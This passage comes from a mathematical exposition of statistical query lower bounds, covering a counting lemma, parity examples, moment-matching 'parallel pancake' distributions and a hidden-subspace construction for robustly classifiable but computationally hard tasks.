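The following lemma, a version of a result by Feldman and colleagues that built on a short proof by Balázs Szörényi, makes this precise. Suppose the family has N members, the correlation between any two different members is at most β in absolute value, and the correlation of any member with itself is at most B. A query h excludes a member M if E_M[h] and E_R[h] differ by more than τ. If τ² is larger than β, one query excludes at most B/(τ² − β) members.

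1. Let a be the number of excluded members, and give each a sign sᵢ, which is +1 if its average of h lies above the reference average and −1 if it lies below. Let G be the sum of all sᵢgᵢ over the excluded members. Each one contributes more than τ to E_R[h·G], so E_R[h·G] > aτ.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of E_R[h·G] is at most E_R[h²]·E_R[G²]. Since h lies between 0 and 1, the first factor is at most 1.
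3. Multiplying out G² gives a sum of correlations with signs. The a terms that pair a member with itself are at most B each, and the a(a − 1) others are at most β each, so E_R[G²] ≤ aB + a²β.
4. Together these give a²τ² < aB + a²β. Dividing by a and rearranging gives a < B/(τ² − β).

The bound on the number of queries follows by counting. Consider a learner that only has to detect whether the data come from R or from some member of the family. Let the oracle answer every query with the exact reference average E_R[h]. This is a permitted answer for R, and also for every member that the query does not exclude. After Q queries, the learner has excluded at most QB/(τ² − β) members. If this is less than N, at least one member would have allowed exactly the same answers, and the learner cannot tell it from R. Detection therefore takes at least

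N(τ² − β)/B

queries. Choosing queries adaptively does not help, because the answers are always the reference averages and carry no information about which member is present. Random choices help only a little. An algorithm that is right with probability 2/3 still needs a third as many queries, by a theorem of Feldman and colleagues.

In a classification task, each member of the family is a pair of distributions and each query returns two averages. If both classes satisfy the correlation bounds, a query excludes at most twice as many pairs, so the lower bound is halved.

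The third step uses only the total correlation among the excluded members, so it is enough to bound the average correlation in every large subset of the family. Feldman and colleagues used this refinement for the planted clique problem, in which the learner looks for k mutually connected vertices hidden in a random graph with n vertices. They proved, for a bipartite version of the problem, that when k ≤ n^(1/2−δ) for a constant δ > 0, statistical query algorithms need superpolynomially many queries at roughly the accuracy that n examples allow. For hidden subspaces, the simpler bound on the correlation of each pair is enough.

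The oracle in the proof bends every answer towards the reference average, whereas the errors in a real sample are random. The lower bounds still carry over to algorithms that face only random sampling error, provided that they ask about each example once. To show this, Feldman and colleagues consider an algorithm that asks one yes-or-no question about each of m fresh examples and receives the true answers. A statistical query algorithm can imitate it by asking their stronger oracle for the average answer to each question and then tossing a coin with that bias. This takes m queries at the accuracy of m/δ² examples and lowers the probability of success by at most δ. The argument does not cover algorithms that can return to the same example, because they can read it bit by bit, as in the construction for gradient descent.

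### Parities on 50 bits

The simplest application uses 50-bit strings and a secret set S of positions. A string belongs to class 1 if it has an odd number of ones in those positions and to class 0 if the number is even. All strings within a class are equally likely, and the reference distribution is uniform over all 2⁵⁰ strings.

Half of all strings are in class 1, so the class 1 distribution is twice as dense as the reference on these strings and zero on the others. Its relative deviation is +1 on class 1 and −1 on class 0, and its square is 1 everywhere, so B = 1. For two different secret sets S and T, the deviations agree on a string exactly when the positions in exactly one of the sets contain an even number of ones. This is true of half of all strings, so the agreements and disagreements cancel and β = 0. Reyzin checks a three-bit case by listing all eight strings, and the deviations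 agree on four and disagree on four.

With τ = 0.01, the counting lemma implies that one query excludes at most 1/0.01² = 10,000 secret sets. The two classes don't add a factor of two, because their deviations are negatives of each other, so both answers exclude the same sets. With 2⁵⁰ ≈ 1.13 × 10¹⁵ possible sets, detection takes at least about 113 billion queries. At a tolerance of 0.00001, the bound falls to about 113,000 queries, and at 2⁻²⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸, it falls to a single query and is useless. But answering a query that accurately by averaging would take about 10¹⁵ examples, roughly as many as there are strings.

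A learner who sees the examples themselves can find S easily, because every labelled string gives one linear equation, modulo 2, in the 50 unknown bits that describe S. With 60 random examples, the equations have a single solution more than 99.9% of the time, and Gaussian elimination finds it almost instantly. Kearns used parities to prove that some classes are efficiently learnable from examples but not from statistical queries. Parities also show how far the number of queries can outgrow the number of examples. The class of parities on n bits has VC dimension n, so a number of examples proportional to n is enough, but all 2ⁿ parities are mutually uncorrelated. According to Reyzin, a theorem of Alexander Sherstov implies that this is the largest possible gap, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

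### From detection to classification

The counting lemma concerns detecting that the data differ from the reference distribution, while a learner has to produce a classifier. The two problems are linked because a classifier outputs 0 or 1 for every input, so it is itself a permitted query.

Suppose an algorithm uses Q queries to find a classifier f with an error of at most δ in each class. The average of f is then at most δ over D₀ and at least 1 − δ over D₁. A detector can run this algorithm and submit f as one more query. If the data come from a pair in the family, the answers for the two classes differ by at least 1 − 2δ − 2τ. If both classes follow the reference distribution, the true averages are equal, and the answers differ by at most 2τ. With δ = τ = 0.01, the detector has to distinguish a difference of at least 0.96 from one of at most 0.02. Any algorithm that learns with Q queries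 therefore gives one that detects with Q + 1. If detection needs exponentially many queries, so does learning.

This works even for very poor classifiers. An error of 45% still leaves a difference of 0.1 between the true averages, which is far more than an exponentially small tolerance. The lemma also limits the accuracy of a classifier that the learner outputs without having gained any information. For parities on 50 bits, a classifier with an error of at most 40% in each class has class averages at least 0.1 from the reference average. By the lemma with τ = 0.1, any fixed classifier is this accurate for at most 100 of the 2⁵⁰ secret sets.

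Diakonikolas and colleagues use the same kind of step for a problem without classes. Their learner has to estimate the centre of a Gaussian from samples that an unknown rule has filtered. If it could estimate the centre to within ε/2, it could also tell whether the centre lies at the origin or at least ε away, and they prove that distinguishing these two cases is hard.

Bubeck and colleagues apply the step to both classes at once. If the learner cannot tell either class from the standard Gaussian, it cannot tell the classes from each other. Robust classifiers need no separate argument at this stage, because robust error is never smaller than ordinary error, so a robust classifier would work equally well as the detector's final query.

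Parities are unsuitable as the hard task that Bubeck and colleagues wanted. Flipping one bit in the secret set changes a string's class, so no classifier is robust to changes of Euclidean length 1. Gaussian elimination also makes the task easy outside the query model. Like parities, a better family needs exponentially many members with tiny correlations, but its two classes must also be far apart.

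## Hiding one direction in Gaussian data by matching moments

Bubeck and colleagues generalised a family of distributions from *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) and used it instead of parities. Each distribution in the original family is standard Gaussian in every direction except a hidden one, and along that direction many of its moments match those of the Gaussian.

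### A distribution with one unusual direction

Take a distribution A on the real line, with density A(t), and a vector v of length 1 in d-dimensional space. The hidden-direction distribution Pᵥ follows A along v and is an independent standard Gaussian in all directions perpendicular to v. To draw a sample from it, draw a standard Gaussian vector g and a number t from A, and replace the component of g along v with t:

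x = g − (v·g)v + tv.

Here v·g is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The learner may know A exactly. Only v is secret.

Non-Gaussian component analysis is the problem of finding v from the data, or of detecting that the data are not simply Gaussian. It originates in signal processing, according to *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2025). Anyone who knows v can project the data onto it and look at A directly. A projection onto some other unit vector u gives

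u·x = ρt + √(1 − ρ²)·z,

where ρ = u·v is the overlap of the two directions and z is a standard Gaussian independent of t. In 10,000 dimensions, a randomly chosen u typically has an overlap of about 0.01 with v, so Gaussian noise almost completely covers A.

### Hermite polynomials

The moment of order i is the average of tⁱ. For the standard Gaussian, the odd moments are 0 and the even ones are 1, 3, 15, 105, 945 and so on. The distribution A matches m moments if its first m moments equal those of the standard Gaussian.

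The powers of t are awkward to work with because they correlate with one another. Hermite polynomials recombine them so that they don't. Scaled to suit the calculation below, the first five are

h₀ = 1, h₁ = t, h₂ = (t² − 1)/√2, h₃ = (t³ − 3t)/√6, h₄ = (t⁴ − 6t² + 3)/√24.

Under the standard Gaussian, the average of hᵢ·hⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Any function whose square has a finite Gaussian average is a weighted sum of these Hermite polynomials, and the average of its square is the sum of the squared weights.

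Hermite polynomials also respond to Gaussian noise in a very simple way. Let t = ρs + √(1 − ρ²)·z, where s and z are independent standard Gaussians. If we fix s and average hᵢ(t) over z, the result is ρⁱ·hᵢ(s). For h₂ this is easy to check, since t² − 1 averages to ρ²s² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(s² − 1). A generating function proves it for every i at once. For any number λ,

exp(λt − λ²/2) = the sum over i of λⁱ·hᵢ(t)/√(i!).

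Averaging the left side over z gives exp(λρs − λ²ρ²/2), which is the same function with s in place of t and λρ in place of λ. Comparing the coefficients of λⁱ on both sides gives the factor ρⁱ. Noise therefore weakens high-order polynomials much more than low-order ones. At ρ = 0.1, it multiplies h₂ by 0.01 and h₁₀ by 10⁻¹⁰.

### The correlation between two hidden directions

Suppose A matches m moments and has finite chi-squared divergence χ²(A) from the standard Gaussian. The pairwise correlation of Pᵤ and Pᵥ relative to the standard Gaussian then follows in four steps.

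1. Pᵥ and the reference differ only along v, so the factors for all other directions cancel in the ratio of their densities. With φ for the one-dimensional Gaussian density, the relative deviation of Pᵥ at x is a(v·x), where a(t) = A(t)/φ(t) − 1. A function of d variables has become a function of one.
2. Write a as a sum of terms cᵢ·hᵢ. The coefficient cᵢ is the average of hᵢ under A minus its average under the Gaussian. Since hᵢ is a polynomial of degree i, the two averages are equal whenever i ≤ m, so the sum starts at i = m + 1. The squares of the coefficients add up to χ²(A).
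3. When x is standard Gaussian, u·x and v·x are two standard Gaussians with correlation ρ = u·v. By the noise rule, the average of hᵢ(u·x)·hⱼ(v·x) is ρⁱ if i = j and 0 otherwise.
4. The pairwise correlation is the average of a(u·x)·a(v·x), which is now the sum of cᵢ²·ρⁱ over all i above m. Each power of ρ in this sum is at most |ρ|^(m+1) in absolute value, so

|χ(Pᵤ, Pᵥ)| ≤ |u·v|^(m+1) · χ²(A).

This is the correlation lemma of Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart. To prove it, they first project Pᵥ onto u and show that the projected data have a chi-squared divergence from the Gaussian of at most ρ^(2(m+1))·χ²(A). With nine matched moments and an overlap of 0.01, the factor ρ^(2(m+1)) is 10⁻⁴⁰. An algorithm that looks for v by inspecting the data along random directions will therefore find nearly Gaussian data until it picks a direction close to v.

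The argument depends heavily on the reference being Gaussian. The standard Gaussian is the same in every direction, so one reference works for all v, and only the angle between u and v matters. Its components along perpendicular directions are independent, which gives the cancellation in the first step. Gaussian noise only rescales each Hermite polynomial, so matching the low moments removes exactly the terms that the noise would shrink least.

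### Exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions

At most d directions in d dimensions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more are possible if each pair may overlap slightly. For two random unit vectors, the probability that the overlap exceeds s in absolute value is at most 2e^(−ds²/2), which is 2e⁻⁵⁰ for d = 10,000 and s = 0.1. A set of N random vectors has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that some pair overlaps by more than 0.1 is at most N(N − 1)e⁻⁵⁰. This is below 1 for N = e²⁵, so there is a set of e²⁵, or about 72 billion, directions with all overlaps at most 0.1. If A matches nine moments, the correlation of any two members of the family is at most 10⁻¹⁰ times χ²(A).

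For general d, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart let the overlap be of order d^(c − 1/2), for a constant c between 0 and 1/2, and find a set of directions whose size is exponential in dᶜ. The counting lemma then gives their general theorem, that a statistical query algorithm that learns Pᵥ needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance of about d^(−(m+1)(1/4 − c/2)) times the square root of χ²(A). For small c, each additional matched moment reduces this tolerance by a factor of nearly d^(1/4), so the number of examples needed to answer one query by averaging grows by a factor of nearly √d, which is 100 at d = 10,000.

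### Parallel pancakes

The theorem is useful only if some distribution A matches many moments of a Gaussian but still differs clearly from it. The best-known example is a mixture of narrow Gaussians spaced along the line. In d dimensions, each component becomes a Gaussian that is thin along v and has width 1 in every other direction, so the mixture looks like a stack of parallel pancakes.

The pancakes' positions come from Gaussian quadrature, a classical method for computing integrals. It matches 2p − 1 moments with p points by placing them at the roots of the Hermite polynomial hₚ. Any polynomial f of degree at most 2p − 1 can be written as q·hₚ + r, where q and r have degree below p. The Gaussian average of q·hₚ is 0 because hₚ is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree. Its average over the points is also 0 because hₚ vanishes at all of them. The p probabilities, which are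 all positive, can be chosen so that every polynomial of degree below p, including r, has the same average over the points as under the Gaussian.

Each point must then be spread into a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. To do this, we multiply the points' positions by √(1 − σ²) and add independent Gaussian noise with that standard deviation. This operation leaves a standard Gaussian unchanged, and its effect on the first 2p − 1 moments depends only on those moments, so they still match those of the standard Gaussian.

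With p = 5 and σ = 0.1, the pancakes are centred at 0, ±1.35 and ±2.84. The middle one holds 53.3% of the data, its two neighbours 22.2% each, and the outermost two 1.1% each. Neighbouring centres are more than 13 standard deviations apart, so a histogram along v would show five separate peaks. Yet the first nine moments exactly match those of the standard Gaussian, and the tenth is about 831 instead of 945. The chi-squared divergence is about 2.9.

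With 72 billion directions in 10,000 dimensions, the counting lemma gives a lower bound of only about 25,000 queries for detecting these pancakes at a tolerance of 0.001. But the overlap limit of 0.1 was arbitrary. If pairs may overlap by up to 0.2, there are e¹⁰⁰ directions, and the correlations are still below 3 × 10⁻⁷. By the same lemma, detection then takes more than 10³⁶ queries at the same tolerance, although averaging over about a million examples is enough to answer any one of them.

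Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart used pancakes to explain why all known algorithms for learning mixtures of p Gaussians took time of order d to a power that grows with p. They proved that, in large enough dimension, a statistical query algorithm needs either a number of queries exponential in d^(1/8) or a tolerance of about d^(−p/6). In earlier hard examples, the components overlapped so much that even a learner with unlimited computation would need a great many samples. Pancakes barely overlap, so the difficulty is purely computational. Their drawback for robust classification is that the gaps between neighbouring pancakes shrink in proportion to 1/√p, so matching more moments leaves less room for a robustness radius.

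Researchers have since applied the idea widely. *Continuous LWE* (2020) spaces the pancakes evenly, with separate parameters for their density and thickness. *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Tiegel, 2026) uses pancakes to show that learning an intersection of p halfspaces requires either exponentially many queries or a tolerance of d to a negative power proportional to p.

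A can also be built without narrow Gaussians, by starting from a distribution that suits the problem and correcting its moments with a small polynomial added to the density on a central interval. For any m + 1 target values, there is exactly one polynomial of degree at most m whose total mass and first m moments on the interval equal them. The polynomial has to be small enough that the density stays positive. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026), in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*, use this method for data with missing entries, where an adversary may delete each sample with a probability of up to ε and the learner has to find the centre of a Gaussian. By deleting samples selectively, the adversary can make a Gaussian centred at δ match many moments of one centred at 0, and for fixed ε the number of matched moments grows roughly as 1/δ². *Gaussian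 Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) cuts off a small tail of the Gaussian and corrects the moments in the same way, which gives data that lie entirely on one side of a hidden plane.

### Why the moments must match

If A and the Gaussian differ in a low moment, the hidden direction is easy to find. Suppose that the first m moments agree and that the moments of order m + 1 differ by Δ. For any unit vector u, expand the (m+1)-th power of u·x = ρt + √(1 − ρ²)·z. Every term that contains t to a power of at most m has the same average as it would for Gaussian data. Only the last term differs, so the average of (u·x)^(m+1) is its Gaussian value plus

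Δ·(u·v)^(m+1).

This extra amount has the largest absolute value when u points along v or in the opposite direction. A learner can compute it for every u from the averages of the d^(m+1) products of m + 1 coordinates. Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*, estimate that this takes roughly d^(m+1) examples and a similar amount of time.

If the variance along v differs from the Gaussian value, then m = 1 and a learner in 10,000 dimensions needs 10⁸ averages, as in ordinary principal component analysis. For the five pancakes, m = 9 and the learner needs 10⁴⁰ averages. Each average also carries very little information. The coordinates of v are typically about 0.01, so a product of ten of them is about 10⁻²⁰, and the corresponding average differs from its Gaussian value by only about 10⁻¹⁸.

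Spectral methods need fewer examples. They arrange the estimated moments in a matrix and use its leading eigenvectors or singular vectors to find v. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Tensor PCA and Related Problems via Communication Complexity* (2022) analyses one such estimator. Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues state in *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) that a simple spectral method works once the number of examples is well above d^((m+1)/2). The statistical query bound gives almost the same figure, because answering one query by averaging takes about d^((m+1)/2) examples at a tolerance of about d^(−(m+1)/4).

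A learner with unlimited time can usually succeed with a number of examples proportional to d, because it can test every direction in a fine grid on the sphere, much as robust ERM tests every candidate classifier. A statistical query algorithm can run the same search with exponentially many queries of moderate tolerance. The lower bound therefore limits the running time of statistical query algorithms rather than the number of examples they need, as Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart stress.

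*Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2017) presents an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in d, with a degree that grows linearly in the order of the first moment that differs from the Gaussian's. The paper argues that this order will hardly ever exceed 4 in practice, because matching all third and fourth moments of a Gaussian is already a strict condition. The hard distributions were constructed deliberately, so their hardness is not evidence that a typical non-Gaussian direction is hard to find.

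### Dropping the chi-squared condition

The correlation bound contains the factor χ²(A), which grows as the pancakes become thinner. For the five pancakes, reducing the thickness from 0.1 to 0.001 raises χ²(A) from 2.9 to nearly 390. At zero thickness, χ²(A) is infinite and the bound is vacuous, as happens whenever A gives positive probability to a single point.

Requiring χ²(A) to be finite excluded some natural problems. For example, suppose a learner must distinguish a standard Gaussian from a distribution in which a fraction α of samples lie exactly on an unknown hyperplane through the origin. Along the hidden direction, A has probability α at 0. Its moments can still match the Gaussian's up to an order that increases as α shrinks, but χ²(A) is infinite.

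*SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) proved that the chi-squared condition is unnecessary. Its theorem also covers hidden subspaces of k dimensions, as some earlier extensions did, and requires the moments to match only approximately. For an even m, the averages under A and under the Gaussian may differ by up to ν for any polynomial of degree at most m whose square has a Gaussian average of 1. If k and m are small compared with any power of d, a statistical query algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance of about d^(−m/4) + ν, up to a factor that depends on k and m.

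Pairwise correlations may be infinite here, so the proof looks at one query at a time. It fixes a query, chooses the hidden subspace at random, and shows that the query's average is almost certainly close to its Gaussian value:

1. The high moments of A may be infinite, so the proof first cuts A off outside a large ball. This removes very little probability, and since the query is bounded, its average barely changes.
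2. It then splits the query into Hermite polynomials in d variables. The part of order 0 is the Gaussian average. The parts of order 1 to m contribute almost nothing, because the moments match.
3. A part of higher order i matters only through its restriction to the hidden subspace. For a random subspace, this restriction is typically smaller than the original by a factor of about d^(i/4) or more.

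As in the counting lemma, the oracle can then give the reference average every time, unless the learner makes exponentially many queries.

The exponent in d^(−m/4) is nearly the best possible. The same paper constructs a distribution A that matches m moments but has extra probability d^(−(m+2)/2) at each of the points ±√d. A single query with tolerance about d^(−(m+2)/4) detects it. The query depends only on the length of x, so the algorithm does not need to find the hidden direction.

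When A is discrete, however, the theorem describes only the limits of statistical queries, because lattice methods can find v efficiently from about 2d exact samples. These methods fail when there is a small amount of noise along v, and moderately thick pancakes have such noise.

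## Two well-separated classes inside a hidden subspace

In the hard task of Bubeck and colleagues, both classes match many moments of the standard Gaussian inside the same hidden subspace. The classes must also be far enough apart in that subspace for a classifier to withstand sizeable changes to its input. These requirements conflict because two distributions that resemble the same Gaussian also resemble each other. The construction resolves the conflict by using many hidden directions at once.

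### Interleaved points on a line

Gaussian quadrature, which gave the positions of the pancakes, also gives the starting points for both classes. Class 0 starts as m points at the zeros of the Hermite polynomial hₘ, and class 1 as m + 1 points at the zeros of hₘ₊₁. In a quadrature rule with p points, the point x has probability 1/(p·hₚ₋₁(x)²), a rescaling of the formula used by Diakonikolas and colleagues. The m points match the first 2m − 1 moments of the Gaussian, and the m + 1 points match the first 2m + 1.

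The smallest useful case is m = 2. The zeros of h₂ are ±1, each with probability 1/2. The zeros of h₃ are 0, with probability 2/3, and ±√3, each with probability 1/6. The moments are easy to check:

| Moment | Points ±1 | Points 0 and ±√3 | Standard Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 2 · (1/6) · 3 = 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 1 | 2 · (1/6) · 9 = 3 | 3 |

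The two classes have the same first three moments but different fourth moments, and they share no points. The distance to the nearest point of class 0 is 1 from the other class's point at 0, and √3 − 1, or about 0.73, from its point at √3.

The points of the two classes alternate along the line for every m. The derivative of hₘ₊₁ is a multiple of hₘ, so the zeros of hₘ are the turning points of hₘ₊₁, and exactly one of them lies between any two neighbouring zeros of hₘ₊₁.

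To bound the gaps from below, Bubeck and colleagues use the differential equation that Hermite polynomials satisfy. With p = m + 1 and y = hₚ, the equation is y″ − ty′ + py = 0. Their argument can be shortened as follows. Start at a turning point of y and move away from the origin to the next zero. The ratio q = −y′/y starts at 0 and grows to infinity, and the equation gives

q′ = p + tq + q².

All zeros of hₚ lie within 2√p of the origin, so q′ is at most (q + √p)². This means q needs a distance of at least 1/√p to reach infinity. The same reasoning shows that the distance from a zero out to the next turning point is at least π/(2√p). Points of different classes are therefore at least 1/√(m + 1) apart.

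This bound is close to the actual minimum distance between the classes. With ten points for class 0 and eleven for class 1, both classes match 19 moments. Near the origin, neighbouring points of different classes are between 0.44 and 0.54 apart. The closest pair, at 4.86 and 5.19, is 0.33 apart, compared with the bound of 0.30.

### Blurring the points

Blurring, as in the pancake construction, turns each point into a thin Gaussian, here with variance 1/m². It also multiplies the positions by √(1 − 1/m²) and preserves the matched moments. A and B denote the resulting densities of the two classes.

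The blur makes the ratio of A to the Gaussian density φ smooth and bounded, which the calculation of pairwise correlations requires. It also prevents lattice methods from finding the hidden direction, as they can from exact samples. The ratio A/φ is a sum of m narrow bumps. The outer bumps stay bounded even though φ is tiny there, because the quadrature probabilities shrink at the same rate as φ. Bubeck and colleagues conclude that A/φ is at most a fixed power of m and that each derivative, up to order m + 1, multiplies the bound by at most another such power.

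A variance of 1/m² is large enough for this and small enough to keep the classes apart. Let s be the guaranteed gap between blurred centres of different classes. Shrinking the positions turns 1/√(m + 1) into

s = √(m − 1)/m,

which is just under 1/√m. The blur has standard deviation 1/m, so the gap is √(m − 1) standard deviations wide. Let S_A be the set of numbers within s/4 of a centre of class 0, and define S_B in the same way for class 1. The two sets are at least s/2 apart. A value drawn from A lies outside S_A only if the Gaussian noise exceeds √(m − 1)/4 standard deviations, which has probability at most e^(−(m−1)/32).

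### The limit of a single direction

With one hidden direction, the classes are only s/2 apart, so this argument guarantees a radius of s/4, or about 1/(4√m). At m = 101, both classes match 201 moments and the radius is 0.025. Matching four times as many moments halves the radius.

No other arrangement of points on the line could avoid this. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues faced the same obstacle in *SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Bounded Covariance GMMs* (2023), when they looked for mixtures of Gaussians with widely separated centres. A low-degree polynomial can approximate the function that is 1 on an interval and 0 elsewhere fairly well, so a distribution that matches many Gaussian moments must give every interval roughly its Gaussian probability. Near the origin, even short intervals have appreciable Gaussian probability, so both classes must have data in them.

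Random Gaussian points spread out as the dimension k grows, with typical distances of order √k, and Diakonikolas and colleagues build their mixtures from such points. They need about k^t points to match t moments, because there are about that many independent polynomials of degree t in k variables. They wanted to separate all the clusters from one another while using few of them. For robust classification, only the two classes have to be separated and the number of clusters doesn't matter, so the construction can be simpler.

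### The same signal in k directions

Bubeck and colleagues take k perpendicular unit vectors u₁, …, u_k and repeat the one-dimensional construction along each of them. To draw an input of class 0, draw k independent numbers from A and use them as the coordinates along u₁, …, u_k. Then draw the remaining d − k coordinates from the standard Gaussian. The density of class 0 is thus

A(u₁·x) ⋯ A(u_k·x) · φ(u_{k+1}·x) ⋯ φ(u_d·x),

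where u_{k+1}, …, u_d complete the basis. Class 1 has the same density with B in place of A.

Because the coordinates are independent, the average of a product of powers of different coordinates is the product of their averages. Every polynomial of degree at most 2m − 1 in the d coordinates therefore has the same average in class 0, in class 1 and under the standard Gaussian. In particular, both classes are centred at the origin and have variance 1 in every direction, so neither class averages nor principal component analysis can find the subspace.

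In the smallest case with a second direction, m = 2, k = 2 and there is no blur. Class 0 consists of the four points (±1, ±1), each with probability 1/4. Class 1 consists of nine points: the origin with probability 4/9, the four points (±√3, 0) and (0, ±√3) with probability 1/9 each, and the four points (±√3, ±√3) with probability 1/36 each. The closest points of different classes, such as (1, 1) and (√3, √3), are 1.04 apart, which is √2 times the smallest distance on the line, 0.73.

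For larger m, the points of class 0 near the origin are almost evenly spaced, about π/√m apart, and those of class 1 lie roughly halfway between them. In k directions, class 0 forms a grid and class 1 lies near the centres of its cells. The centre of a k-dimensional cube is √k/2 side lengths from each corner, so once k exceeds 4, a typical cluster near the origin is closer to its neighbours in its own class than to any cluster of the other class.

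### Each class as a mixture of Gaussians

Multiplying out the product of k sums turns each class into an ordinary mixture of Gaussians. Class 0 has one component for every way of choosing a centre along each hidden direction, which makes mᵏ components, and class 1 has (m + 1)ᵏ. If a component uses the points a₁, …, a_k, its centre is

√(1 − 1/m²)·(a₁u₁ + ⋯ + a_ku_k),

and its probability is the product of the probabilities of these points. All components of both classes have the same shape, with standard deviation 1/m in the k hidden directions and 1 in the others. For k = 1, they are the parallel pancakes of Diakonikolas and colleagues.

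With m = 101 and k = 2,000, class 0 has more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ components, so two examples almost never come from the same one. A learner therefore cannot find the classes by looking for dense groups of examples and labelling each group. The task is learnable only because k directions determine the positions of all the components.

### The hard family

The task consists of one such pair of classes for each subspace in a large family. Each subspace has a fixed basis, because rotating the vectors uᵢ within the subspace would change the distributions. The family has near-orthogonality η, meaning that the projection of a unit vector from one subspace onto any other has length at most η.

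Bubeck and colleagues show that random subspaces have this property. They place a fine net of points on the unit sphere of one subspace and take the inner product of each point with each basis vector of the other. If all these inner products are at most η/√k, the overlap of the two subspaces is at most of order η. Each inner product exceeds η/√k with probability exponentially small in η²d/k, so as long as k is small enough, there is a family of subspaces with this property whose size is exponential in η²d/k.

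The construction uses η = d^(−0.49) and takes k to be at most a small power of d. The size of the family is then exponential in a power of d, but that power is very small because η²d = d^0.02, which is only about 1.2 at d = 10,000. With these settings, the construction therefore applies asymptotically but gives no useful family at the dimension of real images. A looser limit on the overlap would allow many more subspaces.

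### The separating sets

Let S_{U,A} be the set of inputs x for which at least 90% of the k hidden coordinates uᵢ·x lie in S_A, and define S_{U,B} in the same way with S_B. Take any x in the first set and any y in the second. At most 10% of the coordinates of x are outside S_A and at most 10% of those of y are outside S_B. For at least 80% of the directions, x therefore has its coordinate in S_A and y has its coordinate in S_B, and these coordinates differ by at least s/2. By Pythagoras, the distance between x and y is at least

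√(0.8k)·s/2 ≈ 0.45·√(k/m).

The 10% allowance is necessary because a few coordinates nearly always fall outside their sets. With m = 101, each coordinate has about a 1.2% chance of doing so. On average, about 25 of the 2,000 hidden coordinates fall outside their sets, and all 2,000 fall inside for only about one input in 70 billion. An input fails the 90% rule only if more than 200 coordinates fall outside.

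A union bound shows how rare that is. Let q be the probability that one coordinate strays. If more than k/10 coordinates stray, then there is a group of k/10 coordinates that all stray. There are at most 26^(k/10) such groups, and because the coordinates are independent, those in any given group all stray with probability q^(k/10). The probability of failure is therefore at most (26q)^(k/10), which is below 10⁻⁹⁰ in the example. In general, q is exponentially small in m, so for large m the probability of failure is exponentially small in km.

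### The robust classifier

The robust classifier assigns an input to class 0 if it is closer to S_{U,A} than to S_{U,B}, and to class 1 otherwise. Let D be the distance between the two sets, and suppose that an input X of class 0 lies in S_{U,A}. After a change of length less than D/2, it is still less than D/2 from S_{U,A} and more than D/2 from S_{U,B}, so the label stays correct. The same holds for class 1. The classifier therefore has a robustness radius of about

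r = √(0.8k)·s/4 ≈ 0.22·√(k/m),

and its robust error is at most the probability that an input falls outside its set. With m = 101 and k = 2,000, the radius is 0.99, compared with 0.025 for one direction. To change the label, an adversary has to shift a large share of the hidden coordinates, each by an amount of order 1/√m, and the length of the combined change grows with the square root of their number.

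The classifier is also easy to compute given the basis of the hidden subspace. The squared distance from x to S_{U,A} is the sum of the squared distances from the coordinates uᵢ·x to S_A, leaving out the largest tenth of these distances. Computing the coordinates takes about kd multiplications, and the rest is sorting and adding.

Increasing k without limit would make the radius arbitrarily large, but the lower bound requires k to stay well below m·log d/log m. The conference version of the paper by Bubeck and colleagues therefore gives a radius of order (log d)^0.49 for inputs of typical length √d.

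### Why a number of examples proportional to d is enough

A learner that does not know the subspace can use robust ERM with one candidate classifier for each subspace in the family, and near-orthogonality limits the number of candidates. Take the first basis vector of each subspace. Any two of these unit vectors have an inner product of at most η. If η is at most 1/2, their squared distance 2 − 2u·v is at least 1. Balls of radius 1/2 around them then do not overlap, and all of them fit into a ball of radius 3/2 around the origin. Comparing volumes gives at most

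(3/2)^d / (1/2)^d = 3^d

subspaces, so the logarithm is at most 1.1d.

The right candidate has such a small robust error that it almost certainly makes no mistake on the training examples, even under attack. By the simple bound for finite families, about 110d examples of each class are then enough for a robust error of 1%, which is 1.1 million when d = 10,000. The family that Bubeck and colleagues construct is much smaller than 3^d, so the number of examples needed in their task grows more slowly than d.

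## Computing the lower bound

For a two-class task, the counting lemma gives a lower bound of N(τ² − β)/(2B) queries. To apply it to the hidden-subspace task, Bubeck and colleagues needed three quantities: the number N of subspaces in the family, a bound B on the correlation of a class distribution with itself, and a bound β on the correlation between distributions for different subspaces. N is exponential in a power of d. B is also very large, but for suitable parameters it is much smaller than N, and β is tiny.

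### How many subspaces there are

Random subspaces with near-orthogonality η form a family whose size is exponential in η²d/k, provided that k is small enough. The limit on k comes from the net of test points in the proof, which needs a number of points exponential in k·log(k/η). Up to constant factors, log N can therefore be as large as

η²d/k − k·log(k/η).

With η = d^(−0.49), the first term is d^0.02/k. It outweighs the second only if k is below about d^0.01, and then N is 2^(d^c) for some small constant c > 0.

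This value of η is almost as small as it can be, since even two random vectors typically overlap by about d^(−0.5). The rest of the proof would work with a much larger η, as long as η·k times a fixed power of m is at most a negative power of d. In their proof for truncated Gaussians, Diakonikolas and colleagues allow overlaps of order d^(−1/10) and up to d^(1/10) hidden dimensions.

Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals*, build such a family by dividing exponentially many nearly orthogonal unit vectors into groups of k and adjusting each group slightly to make its vectors exactly orthogonal. If any two of the original vectors overlap by at most s, and ks is small, then the subspaces spanned by any two groups overlap by at most slightly more than ks.

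### The correlation of a class with itself

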